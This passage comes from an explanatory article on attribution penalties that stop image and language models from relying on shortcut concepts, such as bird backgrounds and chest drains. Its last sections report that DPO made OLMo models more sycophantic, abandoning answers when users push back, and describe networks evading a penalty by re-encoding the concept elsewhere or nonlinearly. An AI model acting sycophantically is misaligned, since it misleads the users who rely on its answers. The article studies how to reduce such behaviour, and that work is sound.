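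They also checked reliance by masking parts of the image. On photographs of chain saws, they trained two readouts of the same frozen network, one to rely on the saw and the other on the wood, using directions that an automatic method had found in the network's activations. Masking the wood lowered the wood readout's chain-saw score by about 75%, while masking the saw barely changed it. The saw readout's score fell by about 63% when they masked the saw and rose when they masked the wood.

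### Detecting a concept is a different task

A probe also defines a direction, but a good detector can be a poor choice for the penalty. Suppose the background $b$ is 1 for water and −1 for land, and $n$ is unrelated variation that affects two activations equally:

$$z_1 = b + n, \qquad z_2 = n$$

Suppose two activations are $z_1 = b + n$ and $z_2 = n$, where $b$ represents the background and $n$ does not depend on it. The best detector of the background is $z_1 - z_2$, which equals $b$ exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). But changing the background moves the activations along (1, 0), which is also the direction that the difference of means gives. A readout that outputs $z_1 + z_2 = b + 2n$ depends on the background, and its gradient is (1, 1). Its attribution is therefore 0 along the detector's direction and 1 along (1, 0).

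Dreyer and colleagues measured this effect by adding timestamps, brightness or hidden messages to images and recording how the activations changed. In one standard image network, the cosine with the true change was above 0.9 for an estimate equivalent to the difference of means and below 0.6 for directions from probes, where 1 means the same direction. Heatmaps didn't show this difference, because on these images every estimate highlighted the added artifact about equally well.

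The choice of concept direction also affected accuracy. With a frozen encoder and a gradient-times-input penalty, Fel and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of about 90% on Waterbirds using the difference of means and about 80% using a logistic-regression probe. The direction that best separates the two backgrounds statistically gave only 61% to 63%. With the encoder frozen and the direction fixed, switching between attribution methods made little difference.

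### When the concept moves

A penalty can change only the readout when the encoder is frozen. Training the encoder as well allows the activations to change, and the model can still lower its task loss by using the background in ways the penalty doesn't measure.

In a small linear model, the background can move into a direction that the penalty doesn't cover. Let $c$ be the real feature and $b$ the background, independent and each with a variance of 1, and let the correct output be $c + b$. At first $z_1 = c$ and $z_2 = b$. A strong penalty on the direction (0, 1) makes the readout ignore $z_2$, so it outputs $z_1$ alone and is wrong by $b$. Gradient descent then adds the background to $z_1$. With a loss of half the squared error, a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed readout, $z_1$ is $c + 0.1b$ after one step and about $c + 0.65b$ after ten, while the penalty stays at zero.

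In this example the network starts building its own proxy feature at the first step. Fel and colleagues prove that the same happens in two-layer linear networks after a projection removes the direction that carried the concept. The new copy of the concept grows along the direction that the readout already uses for the real features.

Re-estimating the direction fixes the problem in this example. The backgrounds now differ along (0.65, 1), so a readout with weights of 1 and 0 has a nonzero attribution in that direction. Changing the weight on $z_2$ to −0.65 removes this attribution and cancels the background, leaving $c$ as the output.

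On Waterbirds, the background direction barely changed during ordinary training. When Fel and colleagues penalized a fixed direction, using either the gradient or gradient times input, the encoder began representing the background along a different direction. Worst-group accuracy still rose, but less than it could have. In a ten-run test of gradient times input, re-estimating the direction every 50 steps raised it from about 85% to about 95%. The increase came right after the first re-estimate, when the penalty began to act on the direction the network was then using.

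Re-estimating the direction less often worked less well. With 500 or 5,000 steps between estimates, the attribution along the current direction could grow back, and accuracy dropped for a while after each update. The right interval depends on how fast the encoder learns and how much the task loss would fall if the network used the background again.

Dreyer and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing every layer up to the one they penalize. This keeps the direction constant, but it also stops those layers from learning better features for the task. When the penalty is on a later layer and the layers below it can still train, the network has the kind of freedom that let Ferreira and colleagues' classifier satisfy an attention penalty in its top layer alone.

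### When the concept shrinks

Training can lower gradient times input by shrinking either factor. Suppose the activations represent the background as $k$ for water and $-k$ for land, and the readout multiplies this value by $w$. The penalty is the squared attribution, $w^2k^2$. At $w = 2$ and $k = 0.5$, its derivative is 1 with respect to $w$ and 4 with respect to $k$. One gradient descent step on the penalty alone, with learning rate 0.1, changes $w$ from 2 to 1.9 and $k$ from 0.5 to 0.1.

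The attribution has fallen mainly because the encoder now represents the background more weakly. The readout is almost as sensitive to this direction as before, so if later training restored $k$ to 0.5, nearly all of the background's effect would return. The encoder may also represent the background along another direction, in which case the network can keep using it while $k$ shrinks.

Stopping the gradient through the activation prevents the penalty from shrinking $k$. The software still multiplies by $k$ but treats it as a constant when differentiating the penalty. In the example, the same step then changes $w$ to 1.9 and leaves $k$ at 0.5. The task loss can still change the encoder, so the encoding of the background can still move to another direction.

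Fel and colleagues found both outcomes at the last layer of DINOv2. Under the plain gradient penalty, the average activations for land and water stayed apart, and the original background direction still detected the background almost perfectly. Under gradient times input with re-estimated directions, the land and water averages merged for each kind of bird. The researchers then varied how much of the penalty's gradient passed through the activation. With little or none, the background stayed as easy to detect as after ordinary training. Above a critical amount, the original direction abruptly stopped detecting it, and this amount was lower for stronger penalties.

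The second outcome, called erasure, can be incomplete. In another set of runs with gradient times input, newly trained probes detected the background with an AUC of 0.84, down from 0.98. In ResNet-50, an older image network, the background remained easy to detect under the same penalty, so whether the penalty erases the concept also depends on the network.

The plain gradient has its own weakness, which is that rescaling can shrink it without changing the predictions. If the encoder doubles $k$ and the readout halves $w$, the squared gradient falls to a quarter, while gradient times input stays the same. Such rescaling can't explain the Waterbirds results, because it wouldn't improve accuracy on mismatched backgrounds.

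### When the concept becomes nonlinear

A concept can also survive in a form that linear probes can't detect. Let $b$ represent the background and $c$ some other feature, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose the activations store $c$ and the product $bc$. For either value of $b$, $c$ and $bc$ both average zero, so no weighted sum of them is correlated with $b$. But multiplying them gives $c \times bc = b$, so a later layer that can approximate a product can recover the background and use it.

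When Fel and colleagues edited DINOv2's activations directly instead of penalizing an attribution, the original direction stopped detecting the background, but nonlinear probes still could. One of the methods, LEACE, changes the activations so that linear probes can't find the concept. Applied at the ninth block, it lowered the AUC of the original direction to 0.44 and that of a new linear probe to 0.59, both close to chance. Nonlinear probes still scored above 0.98, and within two layers linear probes could detect the background again. Projecting out the background direction, and repeatedly removing the directions that linear probes find, produced the same gap between the original direction and nonlinear probes. The attribution penalties did not produce this gap, because the original direction kept an AUC of at least 0.98 at that block under all of them.

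Frequently re-estimating a shortcut's direction might still encourage the network to encode the shortcut nonlinearly. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues removed the shortcut's current direction at regular intervals. When they did this every ten steps or more often, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the shortcut's variance, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. Right after a new removal, the network was still 80% accurate, close to the best possible 80.6%, whereas a network without the shortcut could reach at most 65.2%.

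At intervals of 20 steps or more, the shortcut came back in linear form instead. That result comes from a single run, but in five runs of a similar simulation with an interval of 20 steps, the nonlinear form took over after about 600 steps. These simulations therefore don't establish a safe interval. They also used projection, which enforces the constraint completely, whereas an attribution penalty trades it off against the task loss.

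### Aligning the groups instead

Some trainers may want the network to stop representing the concept. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, penalize the representation whether or not the readout uses it. For each class $c$ they compare the average activations of examples with an unwanted attribute, $\mu_{c,1}$, and without it, $\mu_{c,0}$:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\|\mu_{c,1} - \mu_{c,0}\|^2}{d}$$

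Here $C$ is the number of classes and $d$ is the number of activations. The penalty requires examples of every class both with and without the attribute, so it can't be computed on Fel and colleagues' training images, none of which shows a bird on a mismatched background. On the usual version of Waterbirds, which includes some mismatches, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 79.0% to 83.2%.

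Deng and colleagues also show why a concept that remains in the activations can matter. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, using a dataset in which few blond people are men. GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When they froze the encoder and trained a new readout on the original, unbalanced data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as for an ordinary encoder. Adding their penalty to GroupDRO raised the accuracy with a new readout to 64.1%.

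A network trained with an attribution penalty may face the same risk, since its encoder can still represent the shortcut. If someone later trains a new readout without the penalty, the network could rely on the shortcut again.

Aligning the averages didn't completely remove the attribute. With the penalty, a linear probe still identified men and women with 72.2% accuracy, down from 92.5%. The penalty also reduced accuracy at detecting lipstick, a related attribute, from 88.4% to 67.8%. When Deng and colleagues continued ordinary training of the whole GroupDRO network for 30 more passes through the data, worst-group accuracy fell to 44.4% with the penalty and 42.6% without it.

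This penalty depends on the scale of the activations. Halving every activation divides the penalty by four, and doubling the readout's weights then keeps the predictions the same. Deng and colleagues therefore treat a low penalty only as a sign that training achieved its stated objective, and use new readouts and probes as separate evidence.

### Chest drains

Fel and colleagues also tried the attribution penalty on a medical shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The training set had 576 patients with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither. The classifier was a linear readout on a frozen encoder pretrained on X-rays.

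Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same readout was trained on data balanced across the four combinations. Penalties on a drain direction estimated from labeled images closed most of this gap, as did the methods that edit activations, so the experiment doesn't show that either approach is better.

In a second version, a language model picked out automatically found encoder features that seemed irrelevant to the disease. Fel and colleagues used these features to estimate up to eight directions at once, and some of the resulting penalties matched or exceeded the 56.0%. The language model was given no drain labels, but the experiment still depended on them, because the 600 images used to estimate the directions had equal numbers with and without drains, and the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images.

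The test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Even 56% is poor for detecting a collapsed lung. As in Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia task, removing the shortcut wasn't enough to make the model accurate.

### Sycophancy in language models

The language-model experiment concerns a behavior that is hard to find in individual training examples. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns to favor one of two replies to each prompt. Earlier research had found that this stage made the OLMo 3 models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to change their answer to a multiple-choice question after a user challenges it. But when Fel and colleagues used another language model to label the training replies, it classified fewer than 1% as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than chosen ones. Removing 30,000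 of the training pairs had little effect.

They estimated a sycophancy direction by comparing the pre-DPO model's activations for replies that gave in with those for replies that stood firm. To check the direction, they added different amounts of it to the model's activations, which varied the share of changed answers from 0% to 90%. During DPO, they penalized the direction's attributed effect on how strongly the model preferred the chosen reply to the rejected one.

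With gradient times input, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, while scores on six benchmarks rose about as much as in ordinary DPO. The result held for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and similar penalty weights worked for all three. The result was least certain for the largest model, in which ordinary DPO had raised sycophancy less. A limitation of the measure is that a model that never changed its answer, even when it was wrong, would count as free of sycophancy.

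The noise and shuffle penalties failed here because they reduced sycophancy only by undoing some of what the model learned from DPO, much as a lower learning rate would. Shuffling had been the best version at the ninth block on Waterbirds, so success in one setting doesn't reliably predict success in another. These penalties are guaranteed to agree in linear models, but that is little evidence of how they behave in a large network. Fel and colleagues suspect that noise and shuffling need some sign of the behavior in individual examples, but they haven't established this.

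The successful penalty worked mostly by changing the layers below the one it acted on. The researchers copied five consecutive layers, ending with the penalized one, from the penalized 7-billion-parameter model into the ordinary DPO model. This reproduced about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy. Copying single layers from above the penalized one had no effect. The concept remained in the activations, since a newly trained linear probe still detected it perfectly. The original direction detected it slightly less reliably than before, and its AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931.

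Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that develops methods of this kind. Goodfire's *intentional design*, an essay on its research program, argues that interpretability can make it possible to align a model's training process. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two people from Goodfire, reports that the company announced the program along with a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1.25 billion. Goodfire therefore benefits if the methods appear to work. However, Fel and colleagues report penalties that failed and link to public code. The Waterbirds experiment is small enough for many outside groups to repeat, but the 32-billion-parameter one requires much more computing power.
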